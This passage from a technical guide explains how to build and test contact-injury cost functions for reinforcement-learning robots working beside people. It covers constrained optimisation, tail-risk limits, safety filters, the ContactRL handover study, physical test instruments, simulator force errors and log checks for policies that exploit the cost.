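| Repeated contact | Number and spacing of contacts, and who receives them | Hard-contact count, dose D and rubbing total S for each person | c_day, c_light, and a charge once S passes 0.5 | Zero for c_day over 24 hours, and an average over a shift for the rest |

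### One sum or separate budgets

The simplest way to combine the terms is to add them and set one limit on the total. Suppose a designer assigns a cost of 0.1 to each light touch, adds c_head, and allows a total of 3 per episode. A policy that touches hands 30 times has a total cost of 3.0. Another policy takes a shorter route at head height. It strikes a forehead once at 0.25 m/s (a cost of 1.2) and touches hands only 18 times, so its total is also 3.0. Twelve fewer light touches offset a blow to the head, and if the shorter route earns more reward, training will favour it.

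A larger weight on the head term only changes how much hand contact counts the same as a blow to the head. With a weight of 100, the blow has a cost of 120. But the budget applies to the average over episodes, so a policy that never touched a hand could still strike a head in one episode out of 40 and stay within the budget.

With separate budgets, savings on one cost cannot offset another. Many constrained algorithms handle them with one multiplier per cost. Training maximises

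J_R − Σ λᵢ (Jᵢ − dᵢ),

where J_R is the expected reward, Jᵢ the expected total of cost i, dᵢ its budget and λᵢ its multiplier. After each batch of episodes, the program updates every multiplier with a step size η:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Jᵢ − dᵢ)).

If holds average 3 against a budget of 1 while light touches stay within their budget, the multiplier for holds rises and the multiplier for light touches falls. The program also learns a separate cost critic for each term, which estimates that term's future cost.

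At any moment this is still a weighted sum, although training sets the weights. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show with a small example that this can fail. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can enter either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy picks each of its two options half the time, but no fixed weights lead to it reliably. If time in the regions is worth more than time at the base, the agent settles in one region and never visits the other. If it is worth less, the agent returns to the base after every visit and spends too little time in the regions. If both are worth the same, every policy scores equally. A robot that has to divide its contacts between two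 workers, each with a daily limit, could have the same problem.

One method keeps updating the multipliers while the agent works and includes them in what the policy observes, so the agent changes its behaviour whenever it falls short of a requirement. The proof for this method covers long-run averages and assumes that some policy can keep every cost strictly below its budget. No policy can do this when a budget is zero, because a cost cannot be negative. For the same reason, the multiplier of a zero budget can rise but never fall, so accidents early in training leave a permanent penalty and the policy may learn to avoid people. The zero budgets for heads and blades therefore need safeguards outside the learned policy.

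### Averages, tails and limits at every step

Even with a separate budget for each cost, rare injuries can go undetected if the budget applies to an average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. To detect this, they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes, which is 100 for the worst 10% in this example.

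Five standard algorithms were evaluated on three simulated navigation tasks, in which a robot must reach a goal among hazards. The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies the algorithms produced also exceeded the budget on average. On one task, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm from 2017, met the budget of 25 with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

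The table shows the same measures for c_hold. In this example, the policy occasionally pins a hand at 100 N for a minute. Each of these holds has a cost of 55, and the cost is otherwise zero. The budget is 1, slightly more than the cost of a one-second hold.

| Frequency of the pinch | Average | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 episodes | 0.55 | 5.5 | 55 | 55 |
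| 1 in 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0055 | 0.055 | 0.55 | 5.5 |

A limit on the average allows this pinch once in 100 episodes, and a limit on the worst 10% still allows it once in 1,000. Limits on a smaller tail catch rarer events but need more data, because 1,000 episodes provide only ten costs to average for the worst 1%.

Another option is a chance constraint, which limits how often the total cost may exceed a bound. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a training method for it. CVaR suits c_hold better because a chance constraint counts a two-second pinch and a ten-minute pinch as one violation each, whereas CVaR also reflects how large each violation is.

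A state-wise constraint is stricter still because it applies at every time step. A limit on the total cost of an episode cannot replace it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.01 per step corresponds to a discounted total of about 1 over a long episode, and a policy could reach that total in a single step. But a separate constraint for each step makes training intractable. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) solves this by storing the highest cost so far and counting only increases above it. If a contact produces 20, 49, 30 and 60 N in four steps, the increases are 20, 29, 0 and 11, which add up to the maximum of 60. An ordinary algorithm that limits cumulative cost can therefore limit the maximum.

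The guarantee still applies only in expectation. If one episode in 100 contains a 1,000 N blow and the others contain no contact, the expected maximum force is 10 N. Zhao and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee safety at every step during training without prior knowledge of how the robot and its surroundings behave. This is another reason to train in simulation and back up the strictest limits with a separate mechanism.

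Strict constraints can also reduce reward. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example in which the best policy under an average budget chooses at random between a safe action and a risky one. A limit on every episode would block the risky action and lose its reward. This kind of averaging is acceptable for light touches, because an extra touch today and one fewer tomorrow harm nobody, but it is not acceptable for blows to the head.

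Tightening the constraint can even make a policy useless. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs on two navigation tasks with many hazards. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped reaching their goals while the worst episodes were still over budget. In simulated walking and running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst episodes within budget and still performed well. The difference seems to be whether episodes that are both safe and successful occur often enough for the policy to learn from them. The evidence is limited because most of the results come from three training runs or fewer and the two groups of tasks differ in many ways. Still, it suggests checking the successful handovers in simulation before tightening a contact-cost budget. If almost all of them pass close to the person's face, the designer should move the workbench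 first.

### Adding history to the state

Reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. Suppose the arm is pressing a pinned hand against a table with 100 N, and the cost has a deadline of half a second. After 0.4 seconds the robot still has time to let go, and after 40 seconds it does not, but the positions and forces are identical, so a policy that observes only those cannot tell the two cases apart. Adding a timer to the observations makes the cost depend only on the current state again. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same step in a more general setting, adding one variable to turn a constraint on a whole trajectory into a problem that standard methods can solve one time step at a time.

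Some terms need no memory. The hold term, for example, depends at each step only on the flag b and the current force. The impact and depth terms need the highest force, depth and absorbed energy so far in the contact. The tool term needs the object's shape class and its position in the gripper. For repeated contact, the policy needs the dose and rubbing totals of each person within reach. The daily count is harder because a rolling 24-hour window strictly requires the time of every hard contact. In practice, the count and the time until the oldest contact expires are usually enough.

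The policy should receive the robot's own estimates of these values. The cost critics exist only during training, so they can use the simulator's exact values, such as whether the hand is trapped.

A designer can also add the remaining budget to the state. Sauté RL (2022) tracks the fraction of the budget left and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) keeps a separate running total for each constraint, which suits a cost with five mechanisms. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaced Sauté's infinite penalty with a bounded one, mainly to make its long-run behaviour easier to analyse.

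*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) also converts the remaining budget into a limit on the next action. For example, the 0.22 m/s limit that applies after a worker's one permitted hard contact of the day turns a 24-hour constraint into one the robot can check at every step.

However, memory does not guarantee safe behaviour. Adding the remaining budget to the state was one of the four approaches that failed in Tetteh and Fleming's dense-hazard tasks. Even with this information, the policy did not find a safe way to complete the task.

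Sometimes the designer knows that history matters but not which variable to store. *TraCeS* (2025) learns a summary of the past from labels on whole episodes, then gives it to the policy and the cost critic. Carers could watch recordings of a robot supporting a patient and mark the ones they find unacceptable. This could help with comfort, where people can judge many recordings. Rare injuries would provide too few labelled cases, so an explicit timer or dose is more reliable for them.

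### What to learn and what a filter should enforce

A safety filter is a program that checks each action the policy chooses before it reaches the motors and replaces any that would break a limit. The interlocks for heads and blades in earlier sections are simple filters that stop the arm.

SARA shield, the system by Thumm and colleagues that sets speed limits for tools, shows how a filter can give a guarantee. In every control cycle it plans the next short movement followed by a complete braking manoeuvre, then checks the whole plan against every position the person could reach in that time. The robot carries out the movement if the plan passes; otherwise it brakes using the last plan that passed, so it always has a checked way to stop.

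This guarantee covers the first impact. Thumm and colleagues leave lasting forces to a separate reaction after contact, and they use a definition from earlier work that counts a fully stopped robot as safe. But a stopped robot can keep pressing on a pinned hand, so a filter against clamping also has to open the gripper or back the arm away.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, review the main types of filter. They want limits on contact force to cover its size, rate of change, impulse and the region it acts on, in both brief impacts and sustained contact. Filters that compute the reachable positions in advance run quickly and give the strongest guarantees, but need an accurate model of the robot. Filters that predict ahead during operation adapt better to changing surroundings but need more computation at every step. Control barrier functions,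 which keep a quantity such as distance or energy on the safe side of a boundary, need little computation but can be overcautious under uncertainty. The researchers scored each type from one to five by their own judgement, because no benchmark compares them on the same contact task.

Force itself is hard to filter because the physics changes abruptly when a robot goes from free motion to touching, sticking or sliding, and a mathematical guarantee for one phase often fails in the next. Speed and energy before contact are easier to limit, which suits the tool and head terms. Several barrier functions can also conflict, so that no action satisfies them all. If backing away from a pinned hand would swing the robot's elbow into someone's face, the filter needs an order of priority that the designer has set in advance.

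If a filter blocks every unsafe action, the policy might not need safety costs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims to prove that a robot can learn safety and its task separately and still reach the best safe performance. It also cites earlier findings that a policy that doesn't account for its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. *FAITH* (2026) therefore trains the policy with the filter on, so it adapts to the interventions, and leaves safety out of the task reward. The mathematical equivalence behind that design assumes a perfect filter. No contact filter is close to perfect, because it would have to predict whether a table will block a hand's recoil, and it cannot measure the strain beside a bone.

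A filter makes sense for limits that the robot can check before contact and must never break, such as the zone around the head, unguarded blades, and speed near people. The filter should also handle the release of a trapped hand, as a fixed reaction. The policy can learn choices that make the filter intervene less often, such as which routes avoid places where the robot could trap a hand, which side of a tool to point forward, and how to spread light contacts. If the filter is imperfect, the designer should compute the cost from the action the policy proposed, before any correction. Otherwise the cost is zero whenever the filter intervenes, and training does not discourage the policy from proposing unsafe movements.

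### ContactRL: gentle handovers from an open palm

ContactRL, by Mulkana and colleagues, is one of the few systems that combine a learned contact cost, a safety filter and tests with people. A small arm, the UR3e, picks objects such as screws out of a person's open palm, so some contact with the hand is almost unavoidable. The policy takes the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position as input, and outputs small movements in three directions.

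The reward's bonus for contact below 50 N and its penalty for contact above 50 N are both 50 − F, where F is the force in newtons. The 50 N threshold therefore has no special effect, and each extra newton lowers the reward by the same amount at 20 N as at 200 N. In the final version, the force term has a weight of 2 and reaching the object earns a bonus of 500. Leaving aside two smaller terms for smooth movement, a contact earns 600 − 2F points, which is 580 at 10 N and still 300 at 150 N.

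The policy still learned to be gentle, probably because a soft approach to the palm loses few points. Without the force term, 52% of simulated episodes exceeded 50 N. Adding the term reduced that share to 13%, and the final version reduced it to 0.2%.

Mulkana and colleagues compared ContactRL with two constrained algorithms over 1,000 simulated episodes. SAC-Lagrangian uses the kind of multiplier described above, while CPO restricts each policy update so that the estimated cost stays within budget.

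| | ContactRL | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 87.17% | 33.33% | 55.60% |
| Time for the task | 0.50 s | 0.35 s | 1.08 s |
| Mean force on the hand | 9.9 ± 14.7 N | 6.1 ± 44.0 N | 14.8 ± 29.6 N |
| Contacts above 50 N | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Violation rate as listed | 0.20% | 2.41% | 0.20% |

The counts and rates do not match, since one violation in 1,000 episodes would be 0.1%. CPO has the lowest mean force but the most violations, which again shows that an average can be misleading. ContactRL succeeded far more often than SAC-Lagrangian, with the same number of violations. This is evidence that a well-tuned weighted reward can work better than a constraint when there is one kind of contact with one body part. It is weaker evidence against constraints in general, because the team tried five versions of its own reward and describes no similar tuning for the other two algorithms.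 The simulator also ran at 60 steps per second, which could make a collision in the running example look three times as soft as it is.

For use with people, the team added a filter that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 J. With the stated mass of 0.93 kg, this allows speeds up to 0.80 m/s. According to the paper, the limit keeps the force below 50 N. Under the spring model, however, a rigid 0.93 kg mass moving at 0.80 m/s would hit a free hand with about 133 N, and staying below 50 N would require an energy limit of about 0.04 J. The 0.93 kg is roughly the mass of the gripper alone, so the arm's moving parts would add to the force.

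The forces were much lower in the real trials, in which twelve healthy adults each took part in 30 handovers, with five objects in two positions. All 360 peak forces were below 10 N, and 95% were below 7 N. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest forces and the cube the lowest. The spring model suggests that the gentle approach reduced the forces more than the energy limit did. Even with no contact above 50 N in 360 trials, the true rate of such contacts could be up to about 0.8% at the 95% confidence level, or higher if handovers with the same person resemble each other. The sensor took a reading every 4 milliseconds, so it could miss the peak of a very short impact. The participants were told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the gripper.

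Of the five mechanisms in the table at the start of this section, ContactRL's cost covers only part of the first, the force of the initial impact. The episode ends once the gripper has grasped the object, so a finger caught between the jaws would add nothing to the cost, however long the grip lasted. The simulated hand is a flat plate, so the simulation leaves out edges, heads and tissue depth. Each episode starts with no record of earlier contacts. Mulkana and colleagues name impulse, duration and contact area as subjects for future work.

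### One episode scored twice

Suppose the 4 kg arm works beside one person for just over five minutes and makes 13 contacts. The person is a healthy adult (s = 1) whom no robot has touched that day. The peak cost uses force limits of 140 N for a pinned hand and 280 N for a free one.

| Time | Contact | Peak force | Peak cost | Combined costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:05 | Blunt bump on a free hand at 0.25 m/s | 49 N | 0 | 0 |
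| 0:20–1:20 | Arm pins the hand to a table at 0.25 m/s and holds it at 100 N | 137 N | 0 | c_hold 55, c_day 1 |
| 1:50 | Screwdriver tip reaches the hand on the table at 0.25 m/s | 69 N | 0 | c_sharp 7.8, c_day 2 |
| 2:10–5:10 | Ten touches on a free hand at 0.20 m/s, 20 s apart | 40 N each | 0 | 0 |

The force for the tip assumes, as before, that tissue is a quarter as stiff under a point as under a blunt surface. The peak cost is zero throughout the episode, so a learning program would treat the episode the same as an episode without contact. The combined costs exceed three budgets: 55 against a budget of 1 for holds, 7.8 against 0.1 for tools, and 3 against 0 for hard contacts in one day. The pinch also exceeds the ceilings of 120 N for a brief contact and 43 N for a sustained one, so it would count as a violation even without the earlier bump.

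The training program can also use the separate scores to identify what to change. Releasing the hand after half a second would reduce c_hold from 55 to about 0.5, and leading with the screwdriver's smooth handle would reduce c_sharp to zero.

With an exponent of 4 and an assumed limit of 100, the ten light touches add only 6.8 to the person's dose, so their cost is zero. If the dose were already 95 late in a busy shift, the same ten touches would push it over the limit, and their cost would be about 0.03. The bump's cost also depends on earlier contacts. It is zero because the bump is the first hard contact of the day, but it would be 2 if the bump came after the pinch and the tip.

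### When the peak cost alone is enough

A peak cost needs one limit for each body region and type of contact. The combined cost adds about a dozen settings, including the fixed penalty for trapping, the margin for vulnerable people, and the exponent and half-life of the dose. Injury data support few of these settings. A wrist sensor can measure force, but estimating tissue depth or recognising a tool requires a model or a camera. More constraints also make training harder. Tetteh and Fleming saw robots stop doing their task under a single strict cost, and nobody has shown that a policy can learn with all five terms together.

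A fair test should also use the best limit for the peak cost. If the designer lowers it to 44 N, the threshold for unrestricted brief contact in the draft ISO report, the peak cost in the episode above is 0.11 for the bump, 2.1 for the pinch and 0.57 for the tip. This simple change penalizes every contact that the combined costs do. It also slows the arm to 0.22 m/s near free hands and 0.08 m/s wherever it could pin a hand, which may be acceptable if the robot rarely works near people.

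The lower limit still leaves out what happens after the first impact. The pinch scores 2.1 whether it lasts one second or sixty, so letting go sooner does not lower the score. Holding a hand at 40 N for five minutes has zero cost. A screwdriver tip could reach a pinned hand at 0.16 m/s without exceeding 44 N, although the limit for a point is 0.10 m/s, and a cable end could touch an eye with almost no force.

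The argument about sensors is weak for the hold term, which can use the same force sensor plus a clock. A trapping flag makes the term more accurate, but even without one, a penalty on any force that persists after half a second would apply to the minute-long pinch. Training is also easier with this term than with the peak alone, because the policy gets a signal at every step of a hold. The designer should therefore add the hold term first and use a filter to keep heads and blades out of reach. The filter affects the learning problem only through its interventions. The tool term is worth adding once the robot carries more than blunt objects, and the dose term is worth adding once the robot touches the same people many times a day. The depth term matters mainly for robots that press on the trunk or lift patients.

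A low peak limit can be enough for a blunt arm bolted to a bench, if guards keep heads away, no nearby surface could trap a hand, and contact happens only a few times a week.

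## Testing whether the cost catches these injuries

In the previous section's scored episode, a minute-long pinch had a peak cost of zero and a hold cost of 55. Both numbers depend on simulated forces, which may be wrong. The designer should compare those forces with measurements on a real robot, then score some contacts whose right answer is known in advance. The designer should also check the trained policy's logs, because a policy can keep the cost low without keeping people safe.

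### Measuring contact on a real robot

The usual measuring instrument stands in for a body part. A padded plate slides on guides against a spring, with a force sensor behind the spring. The tester chooses the spring and padding to match the body region and lays a pressure-sensitive foil on top. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), from a European project on robot safety, explains how to use the instrument where a robot could trap someone.

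The tester fixes the instrument to a frame at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring, warms up the robot for an hour, and runs the final program with the real tool and workpiece. The tester runs each collision three times, and the robot fails if any reading exceeds the transient limit in the first 0.5 s or the quasi-static limit after that. The foil records only one image of the highest pressures, so the tester has to use the same pressure value for both phases.

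Two of COVR's rules are hard to apply to learned policies. Any change to the robot's program requires a new validation, so every round of retraining would require one. The tester must also switch off protective measures that are not safety-rated, and learned behavior such as slowing down near people has no such rating. Testing the worst speed and posture that the safety filter allows is more practical, because the result remains valid when the policy changes.

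The American counterpart is the Robotic Industries Association's technical report TR R15.806 (RIA, 2018). It specifies padding and stiffness for each body region but leaves out forces from the person's own movement, such as a hand swinging into a stationary screwdriver. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) covers professional robots in industry and services. Neither document has a newer edition, but the US standard that TR R15.806 supplements changed in 2025, and ANSI, the American standards body, mentions updated test methods among the revisions.

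ISO's final draft of the 2023 document distinguishes four types of contact by whether the body part can move away and how fast the contact builds up. The body part can move away in a push (slow) or an impact (fast), but not in a pinch (slow) or a crush (fast). It counts as free only if the nearest fixed object is at least 500 mm away, which is a useful rule for setting the trapping flag b before contact. The draft says that pushes usually need no test because the person can easily get free, which is a poor assumption for someone who is bedridden.

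The draft's tolerances can also lower a reading. The draft accepts an instrument with 75% of the reference stiffness, which in the spring model would reduce the pinned impact in the running example from 137 to 119 N. It also requires a filter that removes frequencies above about 100 Hz, which would lower the peak of the 8-millisecond impact on a free hand from 49 to about 44 N. A robot that passes by only a few newtons may therefore actually exceed the limit.

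The table shows what this kind of instrument can measure for each of the five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What the instrument records | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Impact peak and later steady force | Harm from a longer hold at the same force |
| Edges and held tools | Force, and pressure averaged over each foil cell | Cuts, punctures and slicing |
| Head and face | Force on a flat, padded plate | Rotation of the head, and injury to the eyes or teeth |
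| Injury below the skin | Total compression, from the force and the spring's stiffness | Strain beside a bone |
| Repeated contact | Force of each touch above the sensor's threshold | Rubbing, recovery, and the total for each person |

For rough surfaces, COVR recommends a thin microfibre cloth over the foil to remove small pressure peaks. On a tool with a sharp edge, the cloth could hide the peak that would cause the injury. The device that Svarny and colleagues used starts recording only at 20 N and stops after five seconds, so it would not record a light touch and would miss most of a minute-long hold. For longer holds, the tester needs a sensor that records until release.

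Some contacts are also hard to measure. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) could not measure downward impacts, because gravity pulled its sliding carriage down, or impacts from the robot's upper arm, because there was too little space. COVR suggests measuring at another point on the path with a similar speed and posture, or slowing the robot until a person can easily avoid it.

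### How far to trust a simulated force

Some simulators treat both bodies as rigid and resolve a collision in a single time step, so the force they compute is the change in momentum divided by the length of the step. In the running example, an elastic collision with the free hand changes the momentum by 0.26 N·s. With a step of a sixtieth of a second, this gives 16 N instead of 49 N, as the first section showed. The table adds shorter steps.

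| Time step | Force from a rigid simulator |
|---|---|
| 16.7 ms | 16 N |
| 5 ms | 52 N |
| 2 ms | 130 N |
| 1 ms | 261 N |

Halving the time step makes this error worse because it doubles the computed force. The designer can detect the problem by running the same collision again with half the time step. If the force doubles, only the momentum change is meaningful, and the designer has to calculate the peak force from the spring formula. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) accordingly checks a rigid simulator by comparing its post-impact velocities with experiments.

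A shorter time step does help in simulators that let the bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) found timing errors in MuJoCo, a simulator common in robot learning, and reduced them by shortening the step during contact. According to *Ostrich* (2026), stiffer contact needs shorter steps, while softer contact makes the simulation less realistic.

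The stiffness setting can also mislead. *Haptic Perception via the Dynamics of Flexible Body* (2025) gives MuJoCo's contact equation as

a₁ + d(bv + kr) = (1 − d)a₀,

where a₀ and a₁ are the relative accelerations of the two surfaces without and with the contact force, v is their relative velocity and r their overlap. The user sets the stiffness k, the damping b (here unrelated to the trapping flag) and the impedance d, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the contact responds. Every term is an acceleration, so the stiffness in N/mm depends on the masses as well as on k. With little damping and d close to 1, it is roughly the reduced mass times k.

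In the running example, k has to be about 144,000 per second squared to give a free hand a contact stiffness of 75 N/mm. If the designer keeps that value but fixes the hand in place, the contact stiffness rises to 575 N/mm and the peak force is 379 N, compared with 137 N in the spring model. It is safer to simulate the measuring instrument as a plate on an ordinary 75 N/mm spring and read the force from the spring.

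Simplified body shapes can also cause errors. In *FACT* (2026), a simplified outer shape for a microwave oven collided with its own door and turntable. A simplified gripper could similarly touch a hand too early, or lack the real gripper's sharp corners. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) reports fluctuating forces in MuJoCo as a block slides, and false energy when the block repeatedly sinks into the ground. A dose of rubbing computed from such forces would be unreliable.

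Simulating soft tissue solves only part of the problem. Masselink, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the human-exoskeleton interaction interface*, compared MuJoCo's deformable bodies with a finite element model. They pressed a ball and a plate into a silicone block, and a plate into a simplified thigh, at 1 to 5 mm/s. The force curves had similar shapes, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but MuJoCo's tissue was too stiff. It also lost too little energy between loading and unloading, at most 3.7% compared with 5.7 to 17.7% in the finite element model. Isolated points carried high forces, so the highest pressure at a single point is a poor input for a cost. Both models were simulations, and neither included an impact.

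*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated contact with measured forces. The team had a Franka arm push into a care manikin and recorded force and indentation. They then repeated the same pushes in simulation and adjusted the simulated tissue until the curves for the forearm and abdomen agreed. This shows that a simulator can reproduce slow pushes it has been fitted to, but it is weaker evidence about a collision at 0.25 m/s, the upper arm (which the benchmark's tasks also involve) or human flesh. The team did not measure how the manikin recovered after each push, so the energy loss remains untested.

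Impacts are harder to compare because the measurements vary. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) measured 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s to check that its force estimates were cautious enough. The forces averaged 98 N with a spread of 44 N, which is larger than the 42 N between that average and the 140 N limit. The instrument was sensitive to off-centre or angled blows. A simulated force that matches the average may therefore understate the force of many real collisions, so the designer should also compare it with the highest readings.

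### Five contacts with known answers

Before training, the designer can test the cost program on its own by scripting the robot's movements. He et al. tested their scoring program this way, for example by commanding deeper pushes and checking that the force score rose. The five tests below do the same for the contact cost. Each includes a harmless version that should receive a cost of almost zero, because a program that penalizes every contact would also pass the harmful tests.

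| Scripted contact | Peak cost | Expected result | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits a pinned finger at 137 N, stops, and presses with 100 N for 60 s | 0 | c_hold about 55, still rising after the stop | Arm bounces off after 23 ms: c_hold 0.02 |
| Screwdriver tip approaches a pinned hand at 0.15 m/s | 0 | c_sharp 2.9 | Smooth handle leads: 0 |
| Arm approaches a free head at 0.25 m/s and stops 10 cm away | 0 | c_head 0.9, without contact | Arm moves away: 0 |
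| Arm slowly presses a chest against a wall with 130 N | 0 | c_deep 1.2 | Force of 50 N: 0 |
| 300 touches at 40 N on one free hand, one a minute, each in a new episode | 0 | c_light above 0 from about touch 190, reaching 0.37 | Touches alternate between two people: 0 |

The peak cost again uses the ISO limits, including 140 N for sustained pressure on the chest. The screwdriver test is hard to pass with any force limit, because the tip produces only 41 N with the softer spring assumed earlier for a point.

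The chest test uses a healthy adult (s = 1) and a slow pain limit of 60 N, the low end of the measured range. The designer should repeat it with a chest half as stiff as the specification assumes. The force stays at 130 N, the depth doubles from 5.2 to 10.4 mm, and c_deep should rise from 1.2 to 3.3. If it doesn't, the program is calculating depth from a fixed stiffness, so c_deep is just another force cost.

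The last test assumes an exponent of 4, a recovery half-life of four hours and a dose limit of 100. A program that wrongly resets the record computes a dose of 0.68 in every episode and never applies a cost. The designer should also run the head test once with tracking off, to check that the program keeps the zone around the last known position.

None of these tests should use a person. With a real robot, instruments with suitable springs can replace the pinned finger and the chest, and a dummy can replace the head. The screwdriver test needs no contact, because the cost starts during the approach.

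### Signs that a policy exploits the cost

A cost can pass every scripted test and still fail in training, because a policy produces far more movements than a designer can script. The four patterns below lower the cost without lowering the risk of injury. The total cost doesn't reveal any of them, so the program has to log other quantities.

| Pattern | Log entry that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Force held just under a limit | Force at each step divided by the limit, with many values between 0.9 and 1 |
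| One long contact broken into short ones | Start and end of each contact and the widest gap in between, with repeated gaps of a few millimetres or under three seconds |
| Contact moved to an unmodelled part | Total force on the person from the physics engine minus the force that the cost program counted, with a difference above zero |
| Harm moved past the end of the episode | Contacts and trapping flag at the last step and after another 60 s of simulation, with force still present |

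Contact forces can also cluster just under a limit because the task happens to need that much force. To check, the designer can train a second policy with a limit of 30 N instead of 44 N. If the forces then cluster just under 30 N, the policy is responding to the limit rather than the task.

In the third pattern, the cost program's list may omit part of the robot, such as a cable, a wrist camera or the back of the gripper, or part of the person, such as the neck or an ear. Success rates do not reveal such contacts. In the bathing benchmark by He and colleagues, one controller completed 102 of 140 trials, but only 79 when success also required touching the correct region and keeping the force below 35% of the pain limit.

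A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator. *Physical AI* (2026) lists overlapping bodies, false impulses and surfaces that stick when they should slide. It recommends replaying a sample of successful movements with a shorter time step or slightly different contact settings and discarding behaviour that no longer works. Tests of a contact cost should also compare each movement's cost in the original run and the replay. If a gentle touch becomes a hard one when the time step is halved, the policy has learned to exploit a simulator error.

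### Searching for hazards with a simulated person

People also do things that the designer did not script. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) placed a simulated worker in a robot cell and let a search program control it. The program chose among 36 combinations of walking and bending, and a separate check worked out whether the arms could reach the robot. The program earned a reward for an unsafe collision, which made dangerous behaviour more likely in later attempts.

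The team tested this on six workplaces, each with a deliberate safety flaw, and ran the search ten times on each. The guided search missed the flaw in one of the 60 runs, and a random search missed it in seven. In one workplace, a scanner slowed the robot enough to make collisions with a worker's arms and body acceptable, but the robot could still hit the worker's head if they bent over the table. The guided search found this hazard after 83 attempts on average, and the random search after 116.

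The search counted a collision as unsafe only if its estimated force exceeded the ISO/TS 15066 limit, so it missed the same injuries as a peak cost. Each attempt lasted at most 1.6 s and ended at the first unsafe collision, so attempts were too short to include a long hold or repeated touches. To find the injuries described in the earlier sections, a designer would have to replace the force ratio with the separate cost terms, let attempts run for minutes, and continue them after contact.

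The guided search missed its one hazard because it settled on a milder collision nearby. Starting it from many positions and lowering the reward for hazards it has already found would help. Huck and colleagues stress that a search can find hazards but cannot prove there are none. They also have a person decide whether each hazard found is realistic, because the simulated worker may move in ways no real worker would.

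### Checking whether uncertain parameters change the ranking

The settings in the combined cost are uncertain, but a designer who has trained several policies can still compare them by scoring the same logged contacts with different settings and checking whether the policies' ranking changes.

Suppose three policies touch one person's free hand during a shift. Policy A makes 40 touches at 40 N, B makes 200 at 20 N, and C makes 120 at 40 N. The table gives their doses for different values of the exponent p, assuming a reference force of 44 N and no recovery.

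| Exponent p | A: 40 touches at 40 N | B: 200 touches at 20 N | C: 120 touches at 40 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 91 | 109 |
| 2 | 33 | 41 | 99 |
| 4 | 27 | 9 | 82 |
| 8 | 19 | 0.4 | 56 |

Policy C is the worst in every row, so the designer can reject it without knowing the exponent p. The order of A and B changes at a p of about 2.3, so the dose gives no good reason to prefer either one. The designer could choose between them on other grounds, such as which one people find less unpleasant to work with.

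The penalty for trapping can have the same effect. With a = 0.2 per second, holding a hand at 100 N for 10 s costs 9.1, and holding it at 20 N for 20 s costs 6.9. With a = 0.5 per second, the costs are 12.1 and 12.9, so the longer hold ranks as worse.

Physical parameters need the same check, but changing them alters the contact and so requires new simulations. If the hand is twice as stiff as the specification assumes, the force of the pinned impact in the running example rises from 137 to 194 N, and c_impact rises from zero to 0.38. The designer should vary tissue stiffness, effective mass, the time step and the robot's detection delay over plausible ranges.

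Changing one parameter at a time can miss combinations that reverse the ranking of policies. The designer can instead draw, for example, 1,000 random combinations of parameter values and count how often each policy has the lowest cost. The designer should count separately for each cost term, not for their sum. A policy that is best in 950 combinations is a much more reliable choice than one that is best in 520.

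Scoring old logs only compares existing policies, so the designer should also retrain with a few extreme settings and rerun the five scripted contacts after every change to the cost program.
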